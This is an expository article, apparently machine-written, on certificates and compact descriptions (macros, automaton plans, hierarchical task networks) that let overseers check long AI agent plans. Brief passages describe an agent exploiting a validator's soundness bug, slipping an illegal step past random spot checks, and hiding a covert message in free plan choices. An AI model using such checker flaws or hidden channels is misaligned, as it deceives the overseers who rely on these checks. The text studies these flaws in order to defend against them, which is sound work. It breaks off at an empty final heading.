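# Short Certificates and Compact Descriptions of AI Agent Plans

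## Plans, certificates and the cost of checking

In artificial intelligence, planning is the problem of finding actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal. A plan determines which actions to take. The simplest kind, an explicit plan, lists them in order. A plan can also be a procedure that generates such a list, or a policy, which is a rule that picks the next action for each situation that may come up. Researchers have written planning programs since at least 1971. AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by acting (for instance, by running commands on a computer), also make plans, and somebody has to decide whether a given plan may go ahead.

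That decision gets hard when the plan is long. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) call checking by hand infeasible, because plans can be very long and the set of possible situations is often huge. They say the need for some check is even greater when the plan is used in a safety-critical application. One response is to require whoever proposes the plan to supply evidence that makes it easy to check. In *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking*, Helmert and Schindler describe independent verification of a system's outputs as one way to increase trust in the system, and they point to fields that already require it. Since 2013, the SAT Competition, a contest for programs that look for true-or-false assignments satisfying a logical formula, has required a machine-checkable proof whenever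 an entrant answers that no such assignment exists. The Hardware Model Checking Competition, which is about unsafe states in circuits, began to require proofs of safety in 2024.

Checking the evidence for an AI agent's plan is attractive because the overseer doesn't need to trust the agent or understand how it arrived at the plan. If the evidence fails the check, the plan doesn't run.

### Planning tasks in STRIPS

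The standard setting for stating all this precisely is STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. The name now mostly refers to the notation. A planning task in STRIPS consists of:

- a set of variables, each true or false (a state gives a value to every variable, so n variables make 2ⁿ states);
- a set of actions, each with preconditions (values that certain variables must have before the action) and effects (values that the action gives to certain variables);
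- a starting state;
- a goal, which lists the values that certain variables must have at the end.

The variables and actions together form the world model, the formal description of what actions do. The goal is the simplest kind of specification. Richer specifications also include what the plan must avoid.

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) illustrates the notation with three toy blocks. At the start, C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The encoding needs 12 variables, such as "C is on A" and "B is clear" (nothing is on it), and 18 actions. The action that moves C from A to the table has the preconditions "C is clear" and "C is on A". Its effects make "C is on the table" and "A is clear" true and "C is on A" false. Moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B solves the task in three actions.

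Checking this plan means simulating it. The checker needs to hold only the current state in memory, beginning with the starting state. For each action, it tests the preconditions, rejects the plan if one fails, and otherwise applies the effects. After the last action, it tests the goal. If the last two moves were swapped, the simulation would stop at the third action, because A would already be on B and "B is clear" would be false. Each action takes at most one pass over its preconditions and effects, so the total time grows in proportion to the length of the plan.

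### The binary counter

Checking a plan takes time proportional to its length. That is quick for three blocks, but a tiny planning task can have an enormous plan. Bäckström and Jonsson (2012) illustrate this with a binary counter in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*. The variables x₁ to xₙ are the digits of a binary number, with x₁ as the lowest digit. There is one action per digit. Action aᵢ requires xᵢ to be false and every lower variable to be true; it makes xᵢ true and all the lower ones false. This adds one to the number, as when 0111 becomes 1000. All variables start false, and the goal is to have them all true.

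For n = 3 the plan has seven actions:

| Step | Action | State afterwards (x₃x₂x₁) |
|---|---|---|
| start | | 000 |
| 1 | a₁ | 001 |
| 2 | a₂ | 010 |
| 3 | a₁ | 011 |
| 4 | a₃ | 100 |
| 5 | a₁ | 101 |
| 6 | a₂ | 110 |
| 7 | a₁ | 111 |

In any state, the only action whose preconditions hold is the one for the lowest false variable, because the action for any lower variable requires that variable to be false when it is already true, and the action for any higher variable requires the lowest false variable to be true. Each step therefore adds exactly one to the binary number, so every plan from all zeros to all ones takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps.

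With 20 variables, the plan has 1,048,575 steps, which a computer can process quickly but a person reading one action per second would need about twelve days to finish without a break. With 64 variables, it has 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 steps, and a machine that simulates a billion of them per second needs about 585 years. The task itself stays small. Action aᵢ has i preconditions and i effects, so the actions contain n(n + 1) of them in total, which is 420 for n = 20 and 4,160 for n = 64. Bäckström and Jonsson also give a counter in which every action changes a single variable, and it still takes sixteen actions to count to 16, so the length doesn't come from letting one action change many variables at once.

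But anyone who has followed the table could continue to n = 64 without seeing the list, because the plan has a pattern that a few lines of recursive instructions can describe. Such a compact plan description is much shorter than the action list it stands for, and its size is at most polynomial in the size of the planning task. However, a checker who unrolls the instructions and simulates them still needs 585 years. To save time, the checker needs a reason to believe the instructions work that doesn't depend on running them.

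### Certificates and checkers

A certificate is extra machine-readable data that lets somebody confirm a claim without redoing the work that found it. The prover, here the agent, supplies the claim and its certificate. The checker, usually a small program, accepts or rejects them. A checker is sound if it never (in some schemes, almost never) accepts a false claim, whatever the prover sends. It is complete if every true claim has some certificate that it accepts. A useful checker needs both properties, since one that rejects everything is still sound.

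The idea comes from software engineering. In *Progress on Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn and Schweitzer define a certifying algorithm as one that delivers, with each output, an easily verified proof that no bug has compromised that output. The user can then be sure of the answer without trusting the program. For example, a program might check whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. If they can, the colouring is the certificate. If they can't, a closed loop with an odd number of lines is a certificate, because alternating colours along the loop would give the first and last points the same colour, and a line joins them. The user can check either certificate in one pass, however large the network or messy the program that searched it.

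Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, apply to planners the general case for certifying algorithms that McConnell and colleagues made in 2011. They observe that an explicit plan already serves as its own certificate for the claim "this plan reaches the goal". Programs called plan validators check it by running the simulation described above. The best known is VAL, which Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, trace to the third International Planning Competition. The competition had given its planning language, PDDL2.1, an agreed meaning, and therefore an agreed definition of a valid plan. INVAL, by Patrik Haslum, follows the official definition of the language more closely than VAL but runs much slower.

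A validator deserves more trust than a planner mainly because it is simpler and easier to inspect, as *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) states explicitly. But validators still have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich found that VAL could confuse P(OA, OB) with P(O, AOB), which look identical once the names run together, and they used this soundness bug to construct an incorrect plan that VAL accepts. VAL also sometimes rejected a valid plan that contained an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 competition instances. Another validator, INVAL, ran forever on certain inputs.

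The wrong acceptance never appeared on the competition benchmarks, but this kind of error seems more worrying for AI agents than for the planners VAL was built for. Competition planners are not designed to look for bad plans that VAL accepts. A system that trains or searches against a checker's verdict might well find such a plan, because any plan the checker accepts counts as a success, even a bad one.

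Abdulaziz and Lammich verified the validator itself. They defined a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing machine-checked mathematical proofs, and proved that their validator accepts a plan exactly when the task is well formed and the plan meets that definition. By their rough count, the definition takes 50 lines, against 224 for the corresponding part of VAL and 163 for INVAL, so a person has less to read before trusting it. The verified validator lost little speed. In a benchmark domain named "visitall", its slowest check took 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.5 for VAL and 51 for INVAL. Users must still trust Isabelle, the 50-line definition and the code that reads the input files, which has not been proved correct. The 2022 work on temporal planning verified a validator for plans whose actions take time.

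As Helmert and Schindler point out, no validator can confirm that a task has no plan or that a plan is optimal. A single list of actions is enough to prove that a plan exists, but proving that none exists requires a different kind of certificate, because the claim covers every possible list.

The usual standard for efficient checking also has a loophole, because it doesn't limit the certificate's length. Dold and colleagues adopt five desirable properties that Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson listed in 2023 for certificates of optimality: soundness, completeness, efficient generation, efficient verification, and generality across planning algorithms. Verification is efficient if the checker's running time is polynomial in the size of the task and the certificate. By that standard, simulating all 18 quintillion steps of the 64-variable counter is efficient, because the certificate is that long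 too. An overseer also needs the certificate to be short relative to the task.

### P, NP, PSPACE and what lies between

Complexity theory can address which planning tasks allow short certificates. It studies how the work needed to answer a question grows with the size of the input, n. Polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, counts as manageable, while exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, does not. The theory sorts yes-or-no questions, such as "does this planning task have a plan?", into classes.

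P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those where every "yes" answer has a certificate of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time, though finding the certificate may take much longer. PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

The polynomial hierarchy lies between NP and PSPACE. A problem in NP is to decide whether some short x passes a test. One level up, the problem is to decide whether there is a short x such that every short y passes, and each further alternation adds a level. Planning against an opponent has this form. Behnke and Steinmetz (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification*, study a game in which one player acts first to stop a second player from reaching a goal. They show that this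 game is one level above ordinary planning in the hierarchy if plans must have polynomial length, and no harder than ordinary planning without that restriction.

A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other question in the class translates into it in polynomial time, which makes it one of the hardest in the class. Researchers usually assume that P, NP and PSPACE all differ, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE.

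Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. The first half of the proof shows that polynomial memory is enough. If a plan visits the same state twice, the actions between the two visits can be removed, so a solvable task with n true-or-false variables has a plan with fewer than 2ⁿ actions. To find out whether state S can reach state T within N steps, a program can try every possible halfway state M and check whether S reaches M and M reaches T, each within N/2 steps. Each halving adds one layer to the program's memory, so N = 2ⁿ takes only about n layers of a few states each. The program is very slow, but it reuses the same memory throughout.

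Second, planning is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, because a planning task can simulate any computation that uses polynomial memory. Variables record the contents of the memory and the position of the machine, actions carry out its steps, and the goal is that the machine accepts its input. Actions with two preconditions and two effects are enough. The plan is a complete trace of the computation, which helps explain why it may be so long.

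If the plan's length has a polynomial bound, the problem drops to NP-complete, because a short plan can be simulated quickly and so serves as the short certificate that NP requires. In one of Bylander's cases, actions only make variables true. Each useful action then adds at least one true variable and none are lost, so if any plan exists, n actions are enough for a task with n variables. Finding the plan can still be very hard, since making one variable true may permanently block another action. This suits oversight, because the agent does the search and the checker only has to simulate the plan.

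The bound on plan length must have a small value, because even a very large number can be written in few digits. The length of the 64-variable counter's plan, for example, fits in twenty digits. Bylander shows that deciding whether a plan of at most k actions exists is still PSPACE-complete in general when k is written in ordinary digits as part of the task.

It can be surprisingly hard to tell whether a restriction on actions keeps plans short. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) study tasks where every action has one precondition and one effect. With five variables, a shortest plan can have up to 29 actions. With six, the maximum is 39, which took about two weeks to compute on one processor core. The binary counter, whose actions are not restricted this way, needs 31 and 63 actions respectively. If shortest plans for the restricted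 tasks always have polynomial length, planning for them is in NP, but nobody knows whether they do.

Edelkamp and colleagues point out that even if some shortest plans in their special case turned out exponentially long, the problem could still be in NP, because other short certificates might exist. This caution applies well beyond that case. The counter's action list, for example, is too long to be useful evidence, but the argument that each step adds one takes a few lines and covers every n. So a long action list alone doesn't rule out a quick check. Bylander's theorem does limit how widely such checks can exist. Helmert and Röger (2025) explain in *Planning and Optimization B7. Computational Complexity of Planning* that planning does not reduce in polynomial time to any problem in NP unless NP equals PSPACE. Unless the two classes are equal, no single polynomial-time checker has a short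 certificate for every solvable task.

### Description, cost and risk

Three quantities describe any scheme for checking plans: the length of the description (the plan together with its certificate), the amount of computation the check takes, and the chance that an accepted plan fails anyway. For the 20-variable counter, full simulation uses a description about a million actions long and has to simulate every action. If the validator is correct, the chance of failure within the world model is zero.

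A checker can do less work if it accepts lower reliability. Suppose the agent writes the state next to every action in a million-step plan, and the checker tests 1,000 steps picked at random. This takes about a thousandth of the work of checking every step. But the checker will miss a single illegal step 99.9% of the time, and a false plan may contain only one.

A plan can pass validation and still fail when executed, because simulation checks it only against the world model, which may be wrong. For example, if a real robot arm sometimes drops blocks but the planning task doesn't model this, the three-block plan passes VAL, INVAL and the verified validator even though the arm may drop a block on the floor.

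## Writing long plans as macros and recursive procedures

The plan for the 64-variable binary counter has 18 quintillion steps, but 64 short definitions can describe it. Let Cₖ be the sequence of actions that changes the lowest k variables from all false to all true. For k > 1, Cₖ consists of Cₖ₋₁, then action aₖ (which makes xₖ true and resets the lower variables to false), then Cₖ₋₁ again. The definitions are therefore C₁ = a₁, C₂ = C₁ a₂ C₁, C₃ = C₂ a₃ C₂, and so on up to C₆₄, which is the whole plan.

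A named sequence like C₃ is a macro. Its parts can be actions or other macros, as long as no macro contains itself, directly or through its parts. A macro plan is a collection of these definitions in which one macro, the root, represents the whole plan. Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson (2014), in *Automaton Plans*, trace macros back to 1972, when Fikes, Hart and Nilsson used them to execute and analyse plans. Later researchers mostly used macros to speed up search, because a planner that treats a useful sequence as one step can look further ahead. For checking, the important property of a macro is that it behaves like a single action, with its own precondition and effect.

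### The Tower of Hanoi in 57 macros

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle that researchers now also give to language models. It has three pegs, A, B and C, and n disks of different sizes. All the disks start on A, stacked in order of size with the largest at the bottom. A move takes the top disk from one peg and puts it on another, and no disk may lie on a smaller one. The goal is to have every disk on C.

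The largest disk can move from A to C only when the other n − 1 disks are all on B. So the plan moves n − 1 disks from A to B, moves the largest disk from A to C, and moves the n − 1 disks from B to C. The first and last parts are smaller copies of the same puzzle. If L(n) is the number of moves, then L(n) = 2L(n − 1) + 1 and L(1) = 1, which gives L(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. For 20 disks, that is 1,048,575 moves.

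Let M(k, X→Y) be the macro that moves the k smallest disks from peg X to peg Y, and let Z be the third peg. Its definition is:

M(k, X→Y) = M(k − 1, X→Z), move disk k from X to Y, M(k − 1, Z→Y)

Macros have no parameters, so moving 19 disks from A to B and moving 19 disks from B to C need separate definitions. If the pegs are arranged in a circle, three of the six routes between them run clockwise (A→B, B→C and C→A) and three run anticlockwise (A→C, C→B and B→A). A macro for a clockwise route uses only anticlockwise macros one level down, and a macro for an anticlockwise route uses only clockwise ones, so each level needs at most three macros.

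With 20 disks, the top level has one macro, M(20, A→C). It uses two macros on level 19, for A→B and B→C. Those two use A→C twice, C→B and B→A, so level 18 has three different macros. Each level below also has three. The total is 1 + 2 + 3 × 18 = 57, or 3n − 3 for n disks. The three macros on the lowest level contain one move each and the other 54 have three parts, so the description has 165 entries, compared with more than a million in the explicit list of moves. For 64 disks, 189 macros are enough.

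A planner can find these macros by itself. *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning* (Jonsson, 2009) presents an algorithm that solves the puzzle in polynomial time. The algorithm generates nine macros per disk, one for every pair of starting and finishing pegs. Three are empty because they start and finish on the same peg.

### Checking macros from the bottom up

Checking the plan formally requires a world model. Jonsson gives each disk a variable whose value is the peg it is on. Three true-or-false variables per disk would also work. Disk 1 is the smallest. The action that moves disk i from X to Y requires disk i to be on X and every smaller disk to be on Z, the third peg. It puts disk i on Y.

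Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson, in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*, give rules for working out what a sequence requires and achieves. In plain terms, when part Q follows part P:

- The checker rejects the sequence if P leaves a variable with a value that contradicts Q's precondition.
- The combined precondition consists of P's precondition and whatever Q requires that P's effects don't already supply.
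- The combined effect consists of P's effects and Q's effects, and Q's value wins if both set the same variable.

The checker applies these rules to the smallest macros first. For three disks there are six macros:

| Macro | Parts, in order | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| M(1, A→C) | disk 1 A→C | disk 1 on A | disk 1 on C |
| M(1, C→B) | disk 1 C→B | disk 1 on C | disk 1 on B |
| M(1, B→A) | disk 1 B→A | disk 1 on B | disk 1 on A |
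| M(2, A→B) | M(1, A→C), disk 2 A→B, M(1, C→B) | disks 1 and 2 on A | disks 1 and 2 on B |
| M(2, B→C) | M(1, B→A), disk 2 B→C, M(1, A→C) | disks 1 and 2 on B | disks 1 and 2 on C |
| M(3, A→C) | M(2, A→B), disk 3 A→C, M(2, B→C) | disks 1 to 3 on A | disks 1 to 3 on C |

The first part of M(2, A→B) requires disk 1 on A and moves it to C. Moving disk 2 to B then requires disk 1 on C and disk 2 on A. The first part has already put disk 1 on C, but no earlier step puts disk 2 on A, so that requirement is added to the precondition. The precondition is now "disks 1 and 2 on A", and the effect is "disk 1 on C, disk 2 on B". The last part requires disk 1 on C, which holds, and moves it to B. This changes the effect to "disks 1 and 2 on B" and gives the fourth line of the table.

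One level up, the checker treats M(2, A→B) as a single action and doesn't check its contents again. At the end, it compares the root, M(3, A→C), with the planning task. The root requires all three disks to be on A, which is how the puzzle starts, and leaves them all on C, which is the goal.

If the agent had written M(2, A→C) as the last part of the root, the checker would reject the plan at that step, because the macro requires disks 1 and 2 to be on A and the first part left them on B.

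The checker saves time by reusing its result for each macro. In the 20-disk plan, disk 1 moves 524,288 times, and the checker verifies all of those moves by examining three macros. It joins parts 108 times (twice for each of the 54 longer macros), and each join requires checking the positions of at most 20 disks. With 64 disks, the 372 joins take a computer well under a second, while simulation would take 585 years.

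Bäckström and colleagues prove that a sequence leads from one state to another if and only if its parts are compatible, the first state satisfies its combined precondition, and its combined effect turns the first state into the second. So the fast check accepts a macro plan exactly when full simulation would accept the expanded list, and unlike a random spot check, it can't miss a single bad step. The checker can compute the preconditions and effects from the definitions, so the agent doesn't have to supply them.

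This partly answers the question of which tasks have short certificates. Bäckström and colleagues point out that planning is in NP for tasks whose solutions have macro plans of polynomial size, even if the action lists are exponentially long, because the macro plan serves as the certificate.

### Forbidden actions and forbidden states

The checker can easily find an action that the specification forbids by searching the definitions that the root uses. Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson show in *From Macro Plans to Automata Plans* that a program can also check in polynomial time whether a particular action occurs between two given positions of the expanded plan.

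Checking whether a plan avoids forbidden states can be much harder. The binary counter passes through every combination of values of its n variables, so it reaches a state that satisfies a given logical formula over those variables exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast way to do it for every formula, even though the counter's macro plan is tiny.

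It helps to turn prohibitions into preconditions where possible. For example, the rule that no disk may lie on a smaller one prohibits certain states. Jonsson's world model instead requires, for each move, that all disks smaller than the one being moved be on the third peg. The ordinary precondition check then enforces the rule with no extra work.

### Why conditional effects can spoil the check

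The summaries in the table stay short because a STRIPS action that sets a variable always sets it to the same value. After a sequence of any length, each variable has either its starting value or the value given by the last action that set it, so one entry per variable is enough to record the result. The combined precondition also needs at most one entry per variable, since requiring two different starting values for the same variable would be a contradiction.

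Some planning languages also allow conditional effects, which happen only if a condition holds when the action is taken. Suppose there are 20 switches and a lamp, and action i flips the lamp if switch i is on. After all 20 actions, the lamp has changed if and only if an odd number of switches were on. There are 524,288 such switch settings, and the lamp can start on or off. If each conditional effect must list the exact values it requires, describing the combined result of the 20 actions takes 1,048,576 conditional effects.

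A better notation, such as the word "odd", would fix this example, but probably no notation fixes every case. A single action with conditional effects can carry out one step of any computation that uses polynomial memory. It needs one conditional effect for each combination of the machine's internal state, its position in memory and the symbol it finds there. Macro S₁ contains this action twice, S₂ contains S₁ twice, and so on. With a polynomial number of these macros, a plan can run for more steps than the computation could take without repeating itself. If the machine stays in its accepting state once it gets there, the plan reaches the goal "the machine has accepted" exactly when the computation accepts its input. A polynomial-time checker for such plans could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time.

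An agent can sometimes avoid the problem by writing a separate macro for each case and putting that case's condition in the macro's precondition. This works only if there are few cases.

### Macro plans as grammars

A macro plan is also a kind of grammar. As *From Macro Plans to Automata Plans* explains, the macros are the symbols to be replaced, the actions are the final symbols, each definition is a replacement rule, and the root is the starting symbol. Each macro has only one rule and the rules never loop back, so the grammar generates a single sequence of actions, whereas an ordinary grammar generates many sentences. Computer scientists use the same type of grammar to compress text.

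The grammar lets an overseer look up any action without expanding the plan. A program computes the length of every macro from the bottom up by adding the lengths of its parts. It can then work down from the root to the action.

Suppose the overseer wants to know move 700,000 of the 20-disk plan. The first part of M(20, A→C) covers moves 1 to 524,287, and disk 20 moves at number 524,288. Move 700,000 is therefore in the last part, M(19, B→C), where it is number 700,000 − 524,288 = 175,712. M(19, B→C) starts with M(18, B→A), which has 262,143 moves, so the program looks for number 175,712 in that macro. It continues like this until it has opened fifteen macros and reaches a single action, which moves disk 6 from B to A. The program can also compute where every disk is at that moment by applying the combined effects of the parts it skipped.

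Bäckström and Jonsson proved that this lookup takes polynomial time for every macro plan of polynomial size. They also proved that some long plans have no short macro description. An agent can execute a macro plan without expanding it, because it only has to remember which macros it is executing and its position in each.

### The 3S class

If every plan for a task is exponentially long, a planner that has to write out every action needs exponential time. A planner that can use macros can sometimes avoid this. Jonsson and Backstrom, in *Tractable Plan Existence Does Not Imply Tractable Plan Generation*, introduced a class of tasks called 3S, for which a program can quickly decide whether a plan exists, but no program can always write the plan out quickly. Giménez and Jonsson (2008), in *The Complexity of Planning Problems With Simple Causal Graphs*, showed that length is the only obstacle,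 because a planner that may answer in macros can produce a plan in polynomial time for every 3S task that has one.

The definition of 3S uses the causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. It has an arrow from u to v if some action that changes v also requires or changes u. In a 3S task, the arrows never form a loop, and each true-or-false variable is of one of these types:

- A static variable can't change or never needs to.
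- A symmetrically reversible variable can always change back under the same conditions on the other variables.
- A splitting variable divides the variables that depend on it into two separate groups, one that needs it false and one that needs it true. A plan never has to change it more than twice, because it can finish everything that needs one value before moving on to the other.

One of their examples has variables v₁ to vₙ, all false at the start, and the goal is to have only vₙ true. The first variable can change at any time. Each later variable vᵢ can change only when vᵢ₋₁ is true and all the variables before vᵢ₋₁ are false. With three variables, the shortest plan changes v₁, v₂, v₁, v₃, v₁, v₂ and v₁. With n variables, it takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps. The algorithm gives most variables vᵢ a macro that sets vᵢ₋₁, changes vᵢ, and resets vᵢ₋₁. Each macro has at most three parts, and its net effect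 is to change one variable.

The algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of variables, but the plans it produces can be far longer than necessary. Giménez and Jonsson construct a 3S task with n variables that has an n-step plan, but for which their algorithm may return a plan with (3ⁿ − 1)/2 steps. For n = 20, that is 1,743,392,200 steps instead of 20. The macro check would accept this plan because it reaches the goal, but the overseer can compute the plan's length from the macros and reject any plan that is too long to carry out. Requiring the shortest plan would take the agent a lot of computation, because finding it is NP-hard for 3S tasks.

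The Tower of Hanoi isn't in 3S, because its variables have three values. Jonsson extended the approach to larger classes that include it, and showed that related algorithms also solve two standard test domains, one where a robot carries balls between rooms and one where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages.

He also gives an example where building macros separately for each variable fails. Variable v₁ starts at 0 and can change only once, to 1 or to 2. Setting v₂ requires v₁ = 1, and setting v₃ requires v₁ = 2. The planner can build a valid macro for each, but no plan can set both v₂ and v₃. A checker would detect the conflict when joining the macros, because the second requires v₁ = 0 and the first has already changed it.

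Bäckström and Jonsson concede that these classes may be too restricted to be of much practical use. This matters less for oversight, because the restrictions are there to guarantee that a planner can find a macro plan quickly, and the check works for a macro plan of any STRIPS task. If an agent finds one by luck, insight or a very long search, an overseer can check it just as efficiently.

### Automaton plans

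A programmer would find 57 macros for the Tower of Hanoi clumsy. A procedure that takes the pegs as arguments needs only one definition per disk. Bäckström and colleagues add this ability in automaton plans. An automaton is a small machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and produces a sequence of actions and calls to other automata. The one for n disks takes three pegs, a, b and c, and moves the disks from a to b by way of c:

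Mₙ[a, b, c] = Mₙ₋₁[a, c, b], move disk n from a to b, Mₙ₋₁[c, b, a]

The 20-disk puzzle then needs 20 automata. A single automaton that calls itself and takes the number of disks as an input would also work, but according to *From Macro Plans to Automata Plans*, some of the properties proved for automaton plans no longer apply if automata can call themselves.

Automata can also choose between outputs depending on their input. In the package domain, one automaton receives the truck's location, the package's location and the destination. If the truck and the package are in different places, it first drives the truck to the package. Then it loads the package, drives to the destination and unloads. The automaton can't observe where the truck is, so it relies on the location in its input, and the plan may fail if the agent supplies the wrong one.

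These abilities make checking harder. A macro has one precondition and one effect, but an automaton that reads k true-or-false symbols has 2ᵏ possible inputs and can produce a different sequence for each. Bäckström and colleagues prove that checking an automaton plan is complete for the class of questions of the form "for every short x, is there a short y that passes this test?", which is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. No polynomial-time method for checking these plans exists unless P equals that class.

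The hard cases arise only when the automata receive a huge number of different inputs. In the Tower of Hanoi, the 20 automata receive only 57 different inputs between them, one for each of the 57 macros, so the checker can turn every distinct call into a macro and proceed as before. A practical checker could accept parameterised procedures and stop without approving the plan if the number of distinct calls exceeds some limit.

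Hierarchical task networks (HTNs) are more expressive than automaton plans. An HTN breaks a task such as "deliver the package" into smaller tasks until only actions remain. Each permitted way of breaking up a task is called a method, and a method can have a precondition on the current state. An HTN can therefore check whether the truck is already in the right place, which an automaton plan can't do. In their comparison, Bäckström and colleagues consider only HTNs in which every task has exactly one possible expansion.

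| Form | What the sequence can depend on | Looking up the i-th action | Checking the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro plan | nothing, it is fixed | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Automaton plan | inputs to the procedure | polynomial time if each automaton always produces sequences of the same length, otherwise unknown | complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| HTN with one possible expansion | inputs and the current state | not polynomial, under standard assumptions | PSPACE-hard |

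A program can translate any macro plan into an automaton plan, and any automaton plan into an HTN, in polynomial time. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time translation works in the opposite direction. HTNs are so hard to check because their choice of actions can depend on the current state. Bäckström and colleagues illustrate this with the rule "always take the applicable action with the lowest number". The rule fits in one line, but deciding whether it leads to the goal is PSPACE-hard.

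This gives an overseer a reason to ask for plans in the weakest form that can express them. The agent may have used an HTN to find the plan, but if the plan can also be written as macros, that version is much easier to check.

### When the decomposition is missing

Hierarchies can also serve as specifications. An organisation might have approved methods for certain tasks and want an agent's plan to follow them. If the agent hands over only a list of actions, the overseer has to work out whether the approved methods could have produced it. This can be difficult even if the list is short and every action is legal.

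Suppose a security robot has to make two patrols. Each patrol visits three rooms in any order, and the robot may switch back and forth between patrols. The approved patrols are {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 5}, {3, 5, 6} and {1, 3, 6}. The robot plans to visit rooms 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. This plan follows the rules because it combines {1, 2, 4} with {3, 5, 6}, but the overseer has to find that pair to verify the plan.

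With 300 rooms, 100 patrols and thousands of approved combinations, there are too many possible selections to try them all. The general problem of deciding whether some of the approved combinations cover every room exactly once is called exact cover by three-element sets, and it is NP-complete. It is a special case of checking a list of actions against a hierarchy, so that checking problem is NP-hard.

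The difficulty disappears if the robot labels each visit with the patrol it belongs to. The checker collects the three rooms with each label and looks them up in the approved list. The labels act as the certificate and record the decomposition, meaning which method the agent used for each task and which actions resulted.

For larger hierarchies, the certificate is a tree with the overall task at the top and the actions at the bottom. If no task can contain itself and every method produces at least one subtask, the tree has at most as many levels as there are kinds of task and action, and no level has more nodes than the plan has actions. A program can therefore check the tree in polynomial time by testing each method against the approved list and simulating the actions. This puts the problem of checking a list of actions without its decomposition in NP for these hierarchies. The patrol example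 shows that the problem is also NP-hard, so it is NP-complete.

The difficulty arises because the robot can interleave its patrols. If the approved methods had no preconditions, and each one fixed the order of its subtasks and required the agent to finish one before starting the next, the methods would form an ordinary grammar. The overseer could then use a standard parser to decide in polynomial time whether the grammar generates the plan. For interleaved work, it makes more sense to ask the agent for the labels. An agent that built its plan by breaking tasks down already has them, and they add only a little to each line of the plan.

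## Why some plans have no short description that can be checked

Macros shorten the plans for the Tower of Hanoi and the binary counter because those plans repeat themselves. A small change to the counter produces plans that mostly don't repeat. *Limits for Compact Representations of Plans* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2011) adds one variable, y, and gives the agent two versions of every counting action. Both versions increase the number by one, but the first also makes y true and the second makes y false. No action has a precondition on y, so the agent can choose either version at every step.

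### Counting the plans

With three digits, a plan has seven steps, and two choices at each step give 2⁷ = 128 different plans. With n digits there are 2^(2ⁿ − 1) plans. They all have the same length, so they are all optimal.

A description of m bits can distinguish at most 2ᵐ plans. For every plan with n digits to have its own description, some descriptions must therefore be at least 2ⁿ − 1 bits long, one bit for each step. For 20 digits that is 1,048,575 bits, or about 131 kilobytes. For 64 digits it is about 2.3 billion gigabytes, although the task itself has only 65 variables and 128 actions. The same limit applies to macro plans, computer programs and compressed files, because it depends only on the number of possible descriptions.

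Nearly all of the plans lack a short description. There are fewer than 2^100,001 descriptions of at most 100,000 bits, so fewer than one in 2^948,574 of the 20-digit plans can have one. Bäckström and Jonsson (2012) prove that for any polynomial limit on description length, the share of plans that fit within it approaches zero as n grows.

In this task y has no purpose, but it could have one in a larger task that includes the counter. Even then, the agent has a problem only if it needs one particular irregular plan. If any plan will do, the agent can keep y false throughout and describe the resulting plan with 64 macros.

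A limit on description length can even help the overseer. An agent that chooses y freely in the 20-digit plan could hide 131 kilobytes of data, such as a message to another program, in its choices. If the overseer accepts only descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, the choices can carry at most about 1,000 bits.

### The planner as a description

A counting argument can't show that none of a task's plans has a short description, because at least one always does. The task, a planning program that lists the task's plans in a fixed order, and a number N together determine the N-th plan. For N = 1, this description is barely longer than the task. Liberatore discusses this representation in *Complexity Issues in Finding Succinct Solutions of PSPACE-Complete Problems* and calls it ugly.

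Bäckström and Jonsson suggest that someone who archives many long plans and rarely needs them could store only the task and the number N, then run the planner again when necessary. This saves space only if N is small, and for most plans of the modified counter, N is about as long as the plan.

This description is useless to an overseer because it amounts to "the first plan that works", and the overseer would have to solve the task to find out whether any plan works. A useful description also has to let a checker quickly confirm that the plan reaches the goal.

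### Guess and check

Suppose an overseer had a sound checker that runs in polynomial time, and every solvable task had a description of polynomial length that the checker accepts. The question "does this task have a plan?" would then be in NP, because the accepted description would be a short certificate for any solvable task, and a sound checker rejects every string for an unsolvable one. Bylander proved that every problem in PSPACE translates into a question of this kind, so every problem in PSPACE would be in NP. Since PSPACE includes NP, the two classes would be equal.

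Bäckström and Jonsson give this proof in a few lines. It uses a method called guess and check, but it requires only that an acceptable description exist, however long it would take to find. So the limit applies to every agent, even one with unlimited intelligence and time.

An agent can't get around the limit by attaching more evidence, such as a formal proof that the description is correct or a list of inductive invariants (conditions that are true at the start and that every permitted step preserves). If the attachment has polynomial length, the description and attachment together still form a string of polynomial length. The proof of the limit applies to that string too, because it doesn't depend on what the string contains.

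The overseer also cannot repair the checker by listing the exceptions, because unless NP equals PSPACE, every sound and fast checker misses infinitely many solvable tasks. If only finitely many solvable tasks lacked an acceptable description, a programmer could store those tasks in the checker and make it complete.

### Stronger checkers and advance preparation

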